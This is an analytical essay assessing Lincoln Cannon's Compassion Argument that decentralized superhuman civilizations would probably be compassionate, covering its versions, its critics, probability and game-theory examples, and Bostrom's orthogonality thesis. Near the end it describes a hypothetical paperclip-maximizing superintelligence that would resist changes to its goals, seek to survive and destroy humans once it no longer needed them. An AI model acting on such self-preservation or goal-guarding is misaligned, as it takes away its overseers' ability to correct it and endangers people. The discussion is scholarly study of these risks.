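# Lincoln Cannon's Compassion Argument: would superintelligence tend to be benevolent?

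## What does the Compassion Argument say?

The Compassion Argument is a philosophical argument that a civilization far more intelligent than ours would probably be more compassionate than we are, provided that we survive to become one and that power in it stays widely spread. Lincoln Cannon, an American philosopher and software engineer, has developed the argument since 2008. He co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and was its president until 2016, according to the biography attached to the association's copy of *New God Argument Version 4.0*. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to extend human abilities. Mormon transhumanists add that humanity should learn how to be "compassionate creators", as Cannon (2015) puts it in *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*.

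The Compassion Argument is one half of the New God Argument, which Cannon and Joseph West worked out in 2008. The other half, the Creation Argument, generalizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. In it, Cannon reasons that if we will go on to create many worlds that repeat our own evolutionary history, then a superhuman civilization probably created ours. Together, the two conclusions imply a creator more compassionate than we are, which Cannon thinks may qualify as God. The Compassion Argument does not depend on the Creation Argument, so readers with no interest in theology can consider it alone.

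### The argument in its current form

Cannon published the present wording in July 2026, in *New God Argument Version 4.0* (2026). Paraphrased slightly, it runs:

1. Courage Assumption: we, as a human civilization, probably will not go extinct before we become a superhuman civilization.
2. Alignment Argument: either we probably will go extinct first, or we probably will centralize power once we are superhuman, or superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are.
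3. Decentralization Assumption: once we are superhuman, we probably will decentralize power.
4. Compassion Conclusion: superhuman civilizations would probably be more compassionate than we are.

The Compassion Argument works by elimination. The Alignment Argument lists three possibilities: extinction, what Cannon calls the Singleton Hypothesis, and compassion. A singleton is one agent or authority with decisive power over everyone else. The Courage Assumption rules out extinction and the Decentralization Assumption rules out the Singleton Hypothesis, which leaves compassion.

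In Cannon's argument, a superhuman civilization is a superintelligent successor to a human one, and it may be biological, artificial or a mixture. Cannon defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across diverse situations, and superintelligence as intelligence greater than that of its evolutionary ancestors in every way. Neither definition includes good values, and Cannon never infers compassion from intelligence. He accepts most of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He bases the argument instead on the distribution of power. Agents who cannot get what they need without one another have to cooperate, and enough cooperation looks just like compassion.

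So the Alignment Argument carries nearly all the weight. In spite of its name it is an assumption, and Cannon labels it as one.

The subject also shifts slightly between the premises and the conclusion. The Decentralization Assumption is about us and our descendants, while the conclusion is about superhuman civilizations in general. Cannon needs the general conclusion because the God of the larger argument is a civilization other than ours. But this means he treats the future we hope for as representative of other superhuman civilizations.

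### What Cannon means by compassion

In *New God Argument Version 3.4* (2019), Cannon defined compassion as the "capacity to refrain from thwarting or to assist with achieving goals", rather than as the feeling most people associate with the word. A friend had objected that compassion, as people ordinarily experience it, often leads to no action, and had suggested "compassionate love" as a stronger term. Cannon agreed that a feeling would be too weak a foundation, but answered that compassion is an effect in his argument. The causes are whatever goals the agents happen to have and a distribution of power that leads them to cooperate in pursuing those goals. He claims only that cooperation at its limit is "practically indistinguishable from compassion".

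The definition therefore requires less than the word "compassion" suggests. A civilization can meet it by merely leaving others alone. It could also be "more compassionate than we are" without being very compassionate. Cannon told the same friend that he was arguing only for rising levels of cooperation as the spread of power comes to require them, not for compassion in any final or superlative sense.

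The definition uses the word "capacity", but Cannon's replies make it fairly clear that he means conduct. Taken literally, "capacity" would make the conclusion nearly trivial, because a more powerful civilization has more capacity to help whether or not it helps.

Whose goals count is harder to settle. In *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (2025), Marek Wójtowicz, a philosopher at the University of Silesia in Katowice, asks whether superhumans would show their compassion to one another, to animals, or to artificial intelligences. Cannon's definition of compassion doesn't specify this, and a civilization whose members cooperate well among themselves might still treat outsiders badly. In his response, *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument* (2025), Cannon granted that the definition needs more elaboration and said that it should emphasize observable behaviour.

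### Trust and prediction

Cannon argues that anyone who trusts that we will become superhuman, and that we will keep power spread out when we do, should also trust that superhuman civilizations would be more compassionate than we are. The argument is conditional, and he writes that it "doesn't prove compassion." By trust he means belief that something is reliable or effective for achieving goals, and he thinks we can have practical and moral reasons for it where evidence is lacking.

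*The New God Argument Begins* (2008), Cannon's publication of the argument's first presentation, uses an example to illustrate the attitude he has in mind. Astronomers discover an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth in five years. Some people despair and others wait for a miracle, but most would start planning how to destroy or deflect it, taking survival as their working assumption. The presenters also compared this assumption to the claim that materials lying on a dock are a ship. The claim is not true, but with some trust and work somebody might make it true.

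So the Courage Assumption is closer to a resolution than to an estimate, and the same is true of the conclusion that depends on it. It would be a mistake to cite Cannon as forecasting that superintelligence will be kind. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not, or who expects a single government or machine to end up in charge, can accept every step of the reasoning and still reject the conclusion. In the 2015 article, Cannon wrote that either or both of the argument's own assumptions might be false, and that we may have only historical and technological reasons to believe them.

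This is still somewhat strained, because Cannon writes the assumptions in terms of probability. A good reason to act as though we will survive is not evidence that we will, except to the extent that acting on it improves the odds. Cannon would stress that exception, since he says of the Courage Assumption that we may have reasons "even to make it true".

### Eighteen years of wording

In *Evolution of the New God Argument* (2019), Cannon says he numbers versions of his argument like software releases because of his profession. The Compassion Argument has changed more than any other part of the New God Argument.

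In August 2008 Cannon, West and Chris Bradford presented three separate arguments for benevolence, the Charity Arguments, at the Sunstone symposium in Salt Lake City. The Charity Argument from Angels, which they considered the weakest, starts from the fact that nobody has stopped us. If advanced civilizations are within reach and could halt our progress as easily as a person could destroy an anthill, they are at least benevolent enough to have let us get this far. According to the Charity Argument from Creation, a civilization that makes worlds would suspect that its own world had a maker too, and would treat its creations as it hoped that maker would treat it.

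The Charity Argument from Faith is a clear precursor of the Compassion Argument. The presenters reasoned that weapons improve faster than defences. Police have vests that resist some bullets, but nobody has much protection from a nuclear explosion. They asked the audience to imagine a weapon that could destroy the planet and cost a few dollars to make. If people were no more benevolent than they are today, doom would be almost certain. Any civilization that survives such a period has therefore probably become more benevolent than ours.

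Cannon (2010), in *New God Argument Version 2.0*, kept only this third line of thought and called it the Benevolence Argument. Its condition was that destructive capacity had grown faster than defensive capacity. In *New God Argument Version 3.0* (2014), where the name Compassion Argument first appears, he proposed instead that posthumans would become compassionate by connecting experientially with the beings they create. He wrote that claim into the Faith Assumption, as the Courage Assumption was then called, so he was assuming a good part of his conclusion. He gave the idea up within a year. *New God Argument Version 3.1* (2015) returned to weapons but dropped the comparison with defence, requiring only that our successors would have more destructive capacity than we do.

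Cannon made an important change later in 2015, in version 3.2, when he specified that the destructive capacity was "decentralized". He explained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that highly centralized destructive capacity might in theory keep growing without any need for more cooperation or compassion, though he thought this unlikely. In version 3.4, in 2019, he replaced destructive capacity with power of every kind. In version 4.0, he explicitly named the singleton as one of the ways things could go wrong.

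In 2026, Cannon described the old versions as "weaker special cases" of the new one, not mistakes that he later abandoned. He says they all rest on the same relationship between decentralized power and compassion. This description is fair for the step from destructive capacity to power, since the ability to destroy is one kind of power. It fits the Charity Argument from Angels less well, because there he infers benevolence from the fact that we haven't encountered interference, which is an entirely different kind of reasoning. Cannon has also described the lineage of version 3.1 in two ways. He now says it is essentially the Charity Argument from Angels, but when he published it, he said it restored an approximation of the Benevolence Argument, which descends from the Charity Argument from Faith.

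More to the point, the premises changed in ways that matter to anyone assessing them:

- In 2010 a civilization could escape the argument by building defences as fast as weapons. In version 4.0 it cannot. If power is widely spread and the civilization survives, Cannon expects compassion, however good its shields are.
- Under version 3.1 a vast arsenal in the hands of one ruler would have satisfied the premise about destructive capacity. Since version 3.2 it has not.
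- The middle option has become narrower. In 2019 it covered every future in which power is no more decentralized than it is today, including one where the present distribution simply persists. In version 4.0 it covers only centralization. A future that stays roughly as we are now fits neither extinction nor a singleton, so the three-way premise is a bolder claim than it used to be.
- "Probably" has come and gone. The 2008 presenters assumed that we *probably* will not go extinct. From 2010 to 2019 Cannon assumed flatly that we will not. In version 4.0 he restored the qualifier.

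Cannon has not always updated the supporting evidence to match the argument's changed wording. In the 2015 article, he cited records suggesting that violence has declined and civil liberties have improved as governments became more powerful. This evidence suited a premise about destructive capacity in general, but it fits poorly with one about decentralization, because a stronger government seems to mean more centralized power. Yet the same evidence appears in the version that Cannon printed in 2022, from which Wójtowicz quotes, even though that version already includes the word "decentralized".

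### Does the conclusion follow?

Wójtowicz put that 2022 text into logical notation, in the most careful formal study of the argument so far. The argument has a simple form: one of three statements is true, two of them are false, so the remaining one is true. Nobody disputes that form. Any problem would be in whether Cannon's other premises make two of the statements false, which depends on the word "probably".

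Cannon assumes that superhumans probably would have more decentralized destructive capacity than we do, and he needs this premise to rule out the statement that they probably would not. The elimination works if "probably" means more than 50%, because a statement and its negation cannot both have a probability above 50%. But Wójtowicz cites a survey in which most people put "probably" at 75 to 80%, while the answers as a whole ranged from 45 to 85%. If "probably" can mean as little as 45%, there could be a 45% chance that superhumans would have more of this capacity and a 55% chance that they would not. Both would then count as probable, so assuming one would not rule out the other, and the deduction would fail. Wójtowicz concludes that the argument is valid only with an added stipulation that "probably" means more than 50%.

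The stipulation has to cover extinction too, now that the Courage Assumption includes "probably" again. This was unnecessary in the 2022 wording, where Cannon assumed without qualification that extinction will not happen.

Cannon called the point "true, important, but not problematic". He noted that Bostrom speaks of probability in much the same way, and that the argument is as strong as its assumptions are probable. Wójtowicz had also read "either … or" as exclusive, so that exactly one of the options could hold, though he thought this made no difference to the formal analysis. Cannon replied that more than one may be true. Cannon's reading is better because the exclusive reading would make the premise rule out a compassionate singleton by definition.

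Cannon is right that the argument is valid. "More likely than not" is an ordinary meaning of "probably", and once he adopts it, the conclusion follows from the premises. But the stipulation doesn't make the premises true. According to the Alignment Argument, at least one of three futures is probable: we die out, somebody takes over, or we learn to get along. This is easy to mistake for a truism because the three look like a complete list of possible futures, but even a complete list need not include one that is more likely than not.

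Some invented numbers show how it can fail. Let extinction be 40% likely. If we survive, let a singleton be 40% likely and decentralized power 60%. And let Cannon's mechanism work well, so that a decentralized superhuman civilization has an 80% chance of being more compassionate than we are, while a singleton has none. The chance of compassion, given survival, is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Extinction is not probable, a singleton is not probable, and neither is compassion. The Courage Assumption and the Decentralization Assumption are both true, at 60% each, and the conclusion is false. (If the risk of extinction is counted in as well, the chance that we get as far as a compassionate superhuman civilization is about 29%.)

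The example is deliberately close. If the singleton has a one-in-ten chance of being compassionate, the figure rises to 52% and the premise holds. Cannon might well argue for that chance, since in 2019 he held only that the conduct of a much stronger party is hard or impossible to predict. If the chance of decentralization is instead raised to 90%, the chance of compassion is 72%. The arithmetic is therefore a small problem for someone confident of a decentralized future, but a large one for someone who thinks it merely more likely than not, because two things that are each probable need not be probable together.

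A stricter sense of "probably" does not help the argument, because it makes the three-way premise harder to satisfy. If "probably" means at least 75%, near what most people in the survey had in mind, the deduction is still valid. But an 80% chance of decentralization and a 90% chance that compassion follows from it give a 72% chance of both, which is below 75%.

If a singleton has no chance of being compassionate, the Alignment Argument requires the probability of decentralization multiplied by the probability of compassion under decentralization to be more than one half, unless extinction or a singleton is itself probable. The second probability is the one Cannon has to argue for. Wójtowicz grants that a growth in destructive capacity is "very realistic" but finds the step from there to compassion "hardly convincing".

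## Why would growing power make a civilization more compassionate?

Cannon has offered two mechanisms, one based on survival and the other on incentives. In the older one, based on survival, weapons improve faster than defences, so civilizations that don't become kinder destroy themselves and the ones that remain are kind. In the newer one, which he worked out in 2019, agents cooperate because they need one another's help to get what they want. The two mechanisms can have opposite effects.

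### Survival under growing destructive power

In the speech *Trust in Posthumanity and the New God Argument*, Cannon (2010) traced weapons from the spear to the bow, gunpowder and the nuclear bomb, at ever shorter intervals. Defences fell further behind at each stage, and Cannon thinks we have survived because people, or at least powerful people, have been benevolent enough to pause before using these weapons. He expects the same of any civilization that advances much further than ours.

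This mechanism is a filter. If unkind civilizations die out, the survivors will be kinder on average than the original population, even if no civilization changed its character. The filter may support some conclusion about superhuman civilizations in general, but it gives a civilization that is still dangerous no particular reason to expect to improve.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the filter could be. Suppose that 1,000 actors can each destroy everything, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The civilization has about a 99% chance of surviving one year, but only about a 37% chance of surviving a century. If a million actors gain the same ability, each one's yearly chance of using it must fall a thousandfold, to 1 in 100 million, to keep the civilization's chance of surviving a century at 37%. If it stays at 1 in 100,000, the civilization has about a 1 in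 22,000 chance of surviving even a year.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) bases a model on the same calculation. If *E* actors can end a civilization and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing it, the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median lifetime is about 0.7/(*EP*) years. For the 1,000 actors above, that is 70 years. Sotos, a physician, puts today's *E* at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. But he also counted more than 1.5 million people who had published scientific articles involving genetic techniques over eight years, including about 180,000 who had published at least five. He thinks a few innovations in biotechnology could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. Even if each of those people had only a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending civilization, the cumulative risk would reach 1% within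 about ten years.

So Cannon is right that something has to change as destructive power spreads, but it's less clear that it has to be compassion. *P* covers every reason an actor might set off a catastrophe, and Sotos lists stupidity, ineptitude and badly designed equipment alongside greed and hate. A compassionate civilization could therefore destroy itself through careless laboratory work, and a careful one might last for a long time without being compassionate.

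Cannon (2010), in *Perspective on the Benevolence Argument*, stressed that benevolence has to rise only "on the whole and among the empowered", not in everyone. This is reasonable when a few people hold the dangerous weapons, but if destructive power is decentralized, nearly everyone is among the empowered and the worst person matters more than the average one. Suppose 999 of 1,000 actors become harmless, while the last has a 1 in 20 chance each year of destroying everything. The civilization's chance of surviving a century is then about 0.6%.

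The security technologist Bruce Schneier has a similar worry about the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that violence has declined over history. *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (Schneier, 2017) describes Pinker's trends, which concern society as a whole, as noisy but roughly linear. Schneier is concerned with the most extreme person using the most extreme technology, whose capacity for harm seems to grow exponentially. If he is right, a civilization could become steadily more compassionate, but not fast enough to keep up with the growing danger from its most extreme members.

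### Other ways to survive

Even if a civilization must act to survive, it has options other than kindness. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people have the usual wide range of motives. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

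Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. Changing motives is the closest to Cannon's remedy, and Bostrom expects it to give "only very partial protection". He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10%. In the simple model above, halving every actor's yearly chance does far more, raising the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 61%. The results differ because Bostrom doesn't assume we know how destructive the weapon will be. Devastation might take hundreds of attackers if each could kill a million people, or just one if a single attacker could kill everyone. Halving the number of attackers helps only if it brings them below the number needed for devastation.

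Bostrom makes an exception for "extreme forms of worldwide re-engineering of human nature". Cannon is a transhumanist, so he can take this exception seriously. He wrote in 2010 that we probably won't survive a technological singularity, a period of explosively fast progress, unless we use the new technology to enhance our benevolence. This is a coherent answer to Bostrom, but somebody would have to carry out that enhancement, because growing power doesn't produce it automatically.

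Policing is the main alternative to compassion. Bostrom imagines a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers when someone appears to be preparing an attack. People in this society need not be any kinder than we are.

Other measures may work against particular threats:

- Deterrence can restrain governments, though not people who are willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence.
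- Better defence lowers the number of actors who can succeed. But Sotos points out that each kind of attack may need its own defence, which people must then manufacture, distribute and use in time.
- A civilization could avoid discovering the weapon. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a cheap and easy method of causing catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". For some such recipes, he thinks, the only protection may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them.
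- A civilization could spread to several planets, so that one attack can't reach everyone. Sotos expects biotechnology to become dangerous before this is possible.

These alternatives weaken the inference from survival to kindness. Suppose that of 100 civilizations, 20 are compassionate, 30 are policed and 50 are neither. If half of each of the first two groups survives, but only 2% of the third, the survivors are 10 compassionate civilizations, 15 policed ones and 1 lucky one. The filter raises the compassionate share from 20% to 38%, but most survivors still aren't compassionate.

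Cannon has a good reply. A civilization that watches everybody has presumably centralized power, so version 4.0 of the argument counts it as a singleton, and the Decentralization Assumption excludes it. Without the policed civilizations, 10 of the 11 remaining survivors are compassionate. Cannon also rejects policing as a solution. In *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*, Cannon (2024) calls centralized powers the greatest threat to humanity's future and says that giving the American executive branch more power to fight back would make matters worse.

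But policing doesn't always produce a singleton. Bostrom treats policing within states and governance between them as separate problems, and two hundred governments could each police their own citizens without any of them ruling the world. In the example, compassionate civilizations remain a majority of the decentralized survivors only if fewer than 18 of the 30 policed civilizations keep power decentralized. The survival mechanism therefore also depends on the premise that effective policing usually centralizes power. This premise is plausible, but Cannon hasn't defended it.

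The same alternatives complicate his account of how we have survived so far. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball through luck rather than care or wisdom ("We have just been lucky"). Nuclear weapons happen to require several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, our present level of benevolence would probably not have saved us.

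In *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must*, Cannon (2013) conceded some of this. He called the survival argument a "probabilistic generalization", allowed that evil superintelligence might occasionally arise, and said that we may always need technological countermeasures as well as compassionate education.

### Cooperation between near-equals

The mechanism of 2019 doesn't require anybody to die. Cannon derived it from two ideas in AI research, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, together with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. The derivation goes roughly as follows:

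1. We can't predict an agent's final goals from its intelligence, so we can't simply assume that intelligent agents will be friendly.
2. Whatever their final goals, all agents need resources, and they often need the same ones.
3. They therefore meet wherever resources are available, and must choose whether to conquer, to cooperate or to do some of both.
4. Agents of roughly equal power are more likely to cooperate. If one is much stronger, its choice is hard to predict.
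5. If power stays decentralized, cooperation increases, and at its limit it is practically indistinguishable from compassion.

Cannon (2021) filled in the fourth step in *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*. An agent that can't get resources without the help or permission of others makes cooperation one of its instrumental goals. Its final goals may remain just as strange, but its behaviour becomes more predictable, and he thinks this makes the agent more trustworthy.

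Cannon gives no payoffs, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, successful conquest 5 and defeat 0. An attack is then worth 5 times its chance of success, so it beats peace only if that chance exceeds 60%. Between equals the chance is about 50%, which makes an attack worth about 2.5, so both sides do better to keep the peace. More destructive weapons can strengthen this result. If war destroys part of what the attacker would gain, so that conquest is worth 4, the attacker needs more than a 75% chance of success. If conquest is worth only 3, even certain victory is no better than peace.

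This is a good argument for Cannon if equal power means an equal chance of winning, but not if striking first is a large advantage. Suppose the side that strikes first wins 80% of the time, and each side has an even chance if both attack at once. Attacking a peaceful rival is then worth 4, compared with 3 for peace. If the rival attacks, waiting is worth 1, compared with 2.5 for attacking at the same time. Each side does better to attack whatever the other does, even though they are equally powerful.

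A smaller first-strike advantage can still lead to an attack if the two sides fear each other. If the first to strike wins 55% of the time, attacking a peaceful rival is worth 2.75, less than the value of peace. But a side should still attack if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

Bostrom calls the extreme case "safe first strike", and the Cold War came close to it. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive nuclear attack in a crisis than they did later. Nuclear strategists widely credit the later stability to each superpower's ability to retaliate after an attack, especially from submarines the attacker could not find. Bostrom asks us to imagine that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. War could then have been much more likely, even if the two sides had been just as evenly matched.

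The two mechanisms can conflict here. The survival mechanism works best when weapons overwhelm defences, while the incentive mechanism requires that retaliation remain possible. Both conditions held during the Cold War, when nobody could stop a nuclear missile but the enemy could still hit back. But weapons that overwhelm defences may also destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate, and Cannon's condition of roughly equal power doesn't rule this out. He does recognize a milder form of the pressure to act before others do when he explains why agents in a decentralized world would keep seeking power: "If I don't risk, others will."

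### From cooperation to compassion

Even if near-equals do cooperate, Wójtowicz's objection that Cannon gives too little support for the step to compassion would still stand. Wójtowicz also uses a dictionary definition of compassion as sympathy for others' suffering and a wish to help, and questions whether compassion in this sense would have any value among posthumans who no longer suffer.

The dictionary definition does little to weaken Cannon's argument, because by "compassion" he means conduct, which he treats as an effect and not a cause. The argument is missing some support, and Cannon accepted in his reply that its logical transitions "merit more explanation".

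Compassion can be an effect in the incentive mechanism, but in the survival mechanism it has to be a cause, because it stops people from using their weapons. If compassionate behaviour is only a product of good incentives, it can't rescue a civilization whose incentives favour attack. In 2026 Cannon instead described compassion as an explanation for decentralized power, and wrote that decentralization would both "cultivate and depend on" cooperation. Perhaps he means that the two reinforce each other. That is a reasonable idea, but distrust and attempts to seize power can also reinforce each other.

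The bigger difficulty is that cooperation and compassion differ even as behaviour. Cannon says that, at any given level of decentralized power, a civilization needs only enough cooperation to survive. The United States and the Soviet Union met that requirement for more than forty years while working hard to thwart each other. Cannon expects the requirement to rise as power grows, until only "sublime compassion" is enough. But growing power increases the need to avoid catastrophic conflict, which people can do without helping one another much.

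Cooperation of this kind also lasts only as long as the agent needs its neighbours. In his 2021 account, Cannon says that an agent discards an instrumental goal once it no longer serves a final goal. An agent that cooperates out of need would therefore stop if it no longer needed its neighbours, while a compassionate agent would not. One could answer that agents prefer reliably kind partners, which would give kind agents an advantage over calculating ones. This seems right to me, but it's an addition to Cannon's derivation, and it works only if agents can tell kind partners from calculating ones.

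Wójtowicz's other question, who would receive this compassion, is harder to answer. The incentive mechanism protects those whose help or permission others need, but not beings with no bargaining power. Cooperation within a group may even come at the expense of those beings. For example, modern people cooperate on an enormous scale, including in factory farming.

Cannon's account of morality leaves little room for this objection, because he thinks that morality "is essentially cooperation". He does consider a related objection, that removing a central power can lead to tribalism and war. He answers that tribalism is fragmentation, not decentralization, since power may be highly centralized within each fragment, while true decentralization spreads power throughout the system by design. This distinction is fair, but as Cannon adds conditions to "decentralization" that make it more likely to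 lead to compassion, it becomes less plausible that we will achieve it.

### The historical evidence

Cannon's historical evidence is the decline in violence. In 2010 he recommended a talk by Pinker to support the claim that we are more benevolent than our ancestors.

In a lecture recorded in Edge's *A History of Violence* (2011), Pinker compared 27 non-state societies with some of the most violent states of the twentieth century. The non-state societies lost an average of 524 people per 100,000 to war each year. Germany lost about 135, despite two world wars, and Japan about 30.

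But this comparison is awkward for Cannon because the violent societies were the stateless ones, which had no central authority. He could reply that they were fragmented rather than decentralized, or that many modern states have spread power through elections, courts and civil liberties even as their governments became stronger. Both replies have some merit, but neither makes the figures evidence that decentralization reduced the killing. The figures fit at least as well with the view that people became more peaceful because somebody was policing them. Pinker offers another explanation in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, crediting Enlightenment humanism to the extent that ideas drove the decline in violence.

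Statisticians also dispute whether war has declined. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, argued that a few enormous wars account for so much of the killing that several decades without one can't establish a trend. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, calculated that the relative calm since the Second World War would have to last at least another century before it clearly departed from the earlier pattern. The long fall in European homicide is better supported, because homicides are small and numerous, and coroners' and town records go back centuries. This is a problem for Cannon because the survival mechanism depends on the rare, enormous events, for which the evidence of a decline is weakest.

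## Does the argument contradict the orthogonality thesis?

Cannon's argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, even though the thesis is the standard objection to expecting superintelligence to be kind. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, while Cannon's argument is about which agents last and how they have to behave among others. His incentive mechanism starts from the thesis, but he also needs a claim about predictability that goes further than Bostrom's thesis.

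### Bostrom's thesis and its qualifications

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use for any purpose. An AI could therefore be highly intelligent and care only about calculating digits of pi, or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

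He attaches three qualifications:

- A very unintelligent mind might be unable to hold very complex goals, because they would need too much memory.
- An agent may not really have a goal unless the goal plays a working part in its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence.
- A mind that can modify itself may not keep certain goals and its intelligence together for long. Bostrom's example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid.

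The thesis doesn't depend on any particular view of morality. Bostrom writes that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand them.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is literally false, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"). He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that isn't too complex to handle and doesn't refer to their intelligence. This claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he sets aside how minds change over time.

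Armstrong argues that a critic who thinks no superintelligence could have some goal G must also believe that a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with that goal would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. The critic must also believe that nobody could build an oracle, meaning a superintelligence that just answers questions accurately. If somebody did, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each available action and pick the best one for G, so the two together would be a superintelligence with goal G.

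This is persuasive about what could exist, but it gives little guidance about what people will build. Armstrong accepts that the first AIs will come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to those teams that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### Cannon's amendment

Cannon responded the same month Bostrom's paper appeared. Bostrom had called his constraints "weak", but Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, considered at least two of them strong. He argued that, for any given mind, innumerable goals are too complex. He also broadened the third constraint, since a mind can undermine itself by changing its surroundings as well as by changing itself. An agent whose purpose undermines it, directly or indirectly, can't perpetuate itself as it is.

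Two years later, in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, Cannon (2014) compared the paper with Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, and found that the book no longer used the word "weak". He considered this an improvement, but still thought the qualifications "defeat the basic point" that intelligence and motivation are independent. He granted that a modified version of the thesis could be very valuable, because the goals of possible minds vary far more than our experience of people and animals would suggest.

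Cannon (2015) named the modified version in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, the range of possible final goals grows as minds become more complex, but never includes every goal. Human intelligence is generally more complex than a butterfly's, yet people may be incapable of some goals that suit a butterfly. Likewise, a mind with an urgent desire to annihilate its environment might not stay intelligent for long. Cannon ended by warning that too many people assume a superintelligence's final goals will be compatible with ours, and that this carelessness could contribute to suffering and destruction.

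Cannon was right about the constraints, but he overstated how much they weaken Bostrom's thesis. Ruling out innumerable goals can still leave innumerable others, just as removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many odd ones. The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis also allow for exceptions. The limit on complexity applies mostly to simple minds, so it matters less as intelligence increases. The constraint on self-undermining goals is the important one for a superintelligence.

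By 2019, Cannon was using the thesis as a premise, and he supported it by pointing out that people have used great intelligence both to help and to harm. In 2021, he made the Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis the first of three steps in his case for decentralizing power.

### Possible minds and persistent minds

The current topic page on Cannon's website, *Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, summarizes his view as a claim about "persistent superintelligence" and lists cooperation among the constraints it probably faces. This combines two different constraints. The first, from the 2015 article, is that a goal must not destroy the mind that holds it, which would apply even to a mind alone in the universe. The second is the need to cooperate, which applies only when there are other minds and restricts behaviour but not final goals.

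The Compassion Argument depends on the second constraint. It would work just as well if Bostrom's thesis had no exceptions at all.

The usual test case is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Killing everyone would be a mistake while it still relied on people to run power stations and repair its hardware. Once it had machines to do those jobs, human extinction would not set back that goal.

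Instrumental convergence makes this worse. Bostrom argues that such an agent would have reason to survive, keep its goal, improve its technology and gather resources, perhaps by sending self-replicating probes into space. People might threaten it, and they are made of matter it could use. It also wouldn't want to reform. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article, compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, since he could foresee the murders. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become kind because it could foresee that fewer paperclips would be made.

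The first constraint rules out a mind that wants to be stupid or to destroy the resources it runs on, but not one that wants to maximize paperclips or calculate pi. A mind that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay would have a good reason to protect the island, but not the people who live there.

The second constraint holds up better, because Bostrom accepts that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that rival superintelligences complicate his reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. He also allows that someone might arrange things so that an agent whose final goal is indifferent to human welfare could best achieve that goal by promoting it. This is very close to what Cannon hopes decentralization will do. But Bostrom worries that the agent would turn on people as soon as it expected to gain more by destroying them.

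The final goal also affects how well the arrangement works. Imagine ten equally powerful agents, each with 10% of the world's resources. One of them sees a 15% chance of conquering the rest, and will lose everything if it fails. Most people in that position would keep the peace. But an agent that values every additional paperclip equally would attack, even though it would probably lose, because attacking yields 15% of the world's resources on average and peace yields only 10%. If the war would destroy half of everything, attacking would yield only 7.5% on average, and the agent would stay peaceful. Cannon expects the need for cooperation to make agents more predictable whatever they want, but here two agents with the same power and options could behave differently because their goals differ.

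Bostrom's paper also makes a point that could help Cannon. An agent whose partners don't trust it may miss out on good deals, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. It would then keep its promises even after it no longer needed its neighbours. But this would protect only those it had made promises to, and it works only if agents can inspect one another's goals.

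The two claims are therefore compatible. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (not Lincoln Cannon) explain that the argument for existential risk from superintelligence adds orthogonality as a premise, because an ethical superintelligence would not threaten human existence. Lincoln Cannon mostly accepts orthogonality.

Cannon would contradict the orthogonality thesis if he claimed that an indifferent superintelligence couldn't exist, or that greater intelligence by itself improves an agent's final goals. He would also contradict it if he claimed that living among equals always makes agents' final goals compassionate, since that would rule out a large class of minds that Bostrom thinks possible. Because he defines compassion as conduct, he can avoid that last claim.

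### Does intelligence itself lead to good values?

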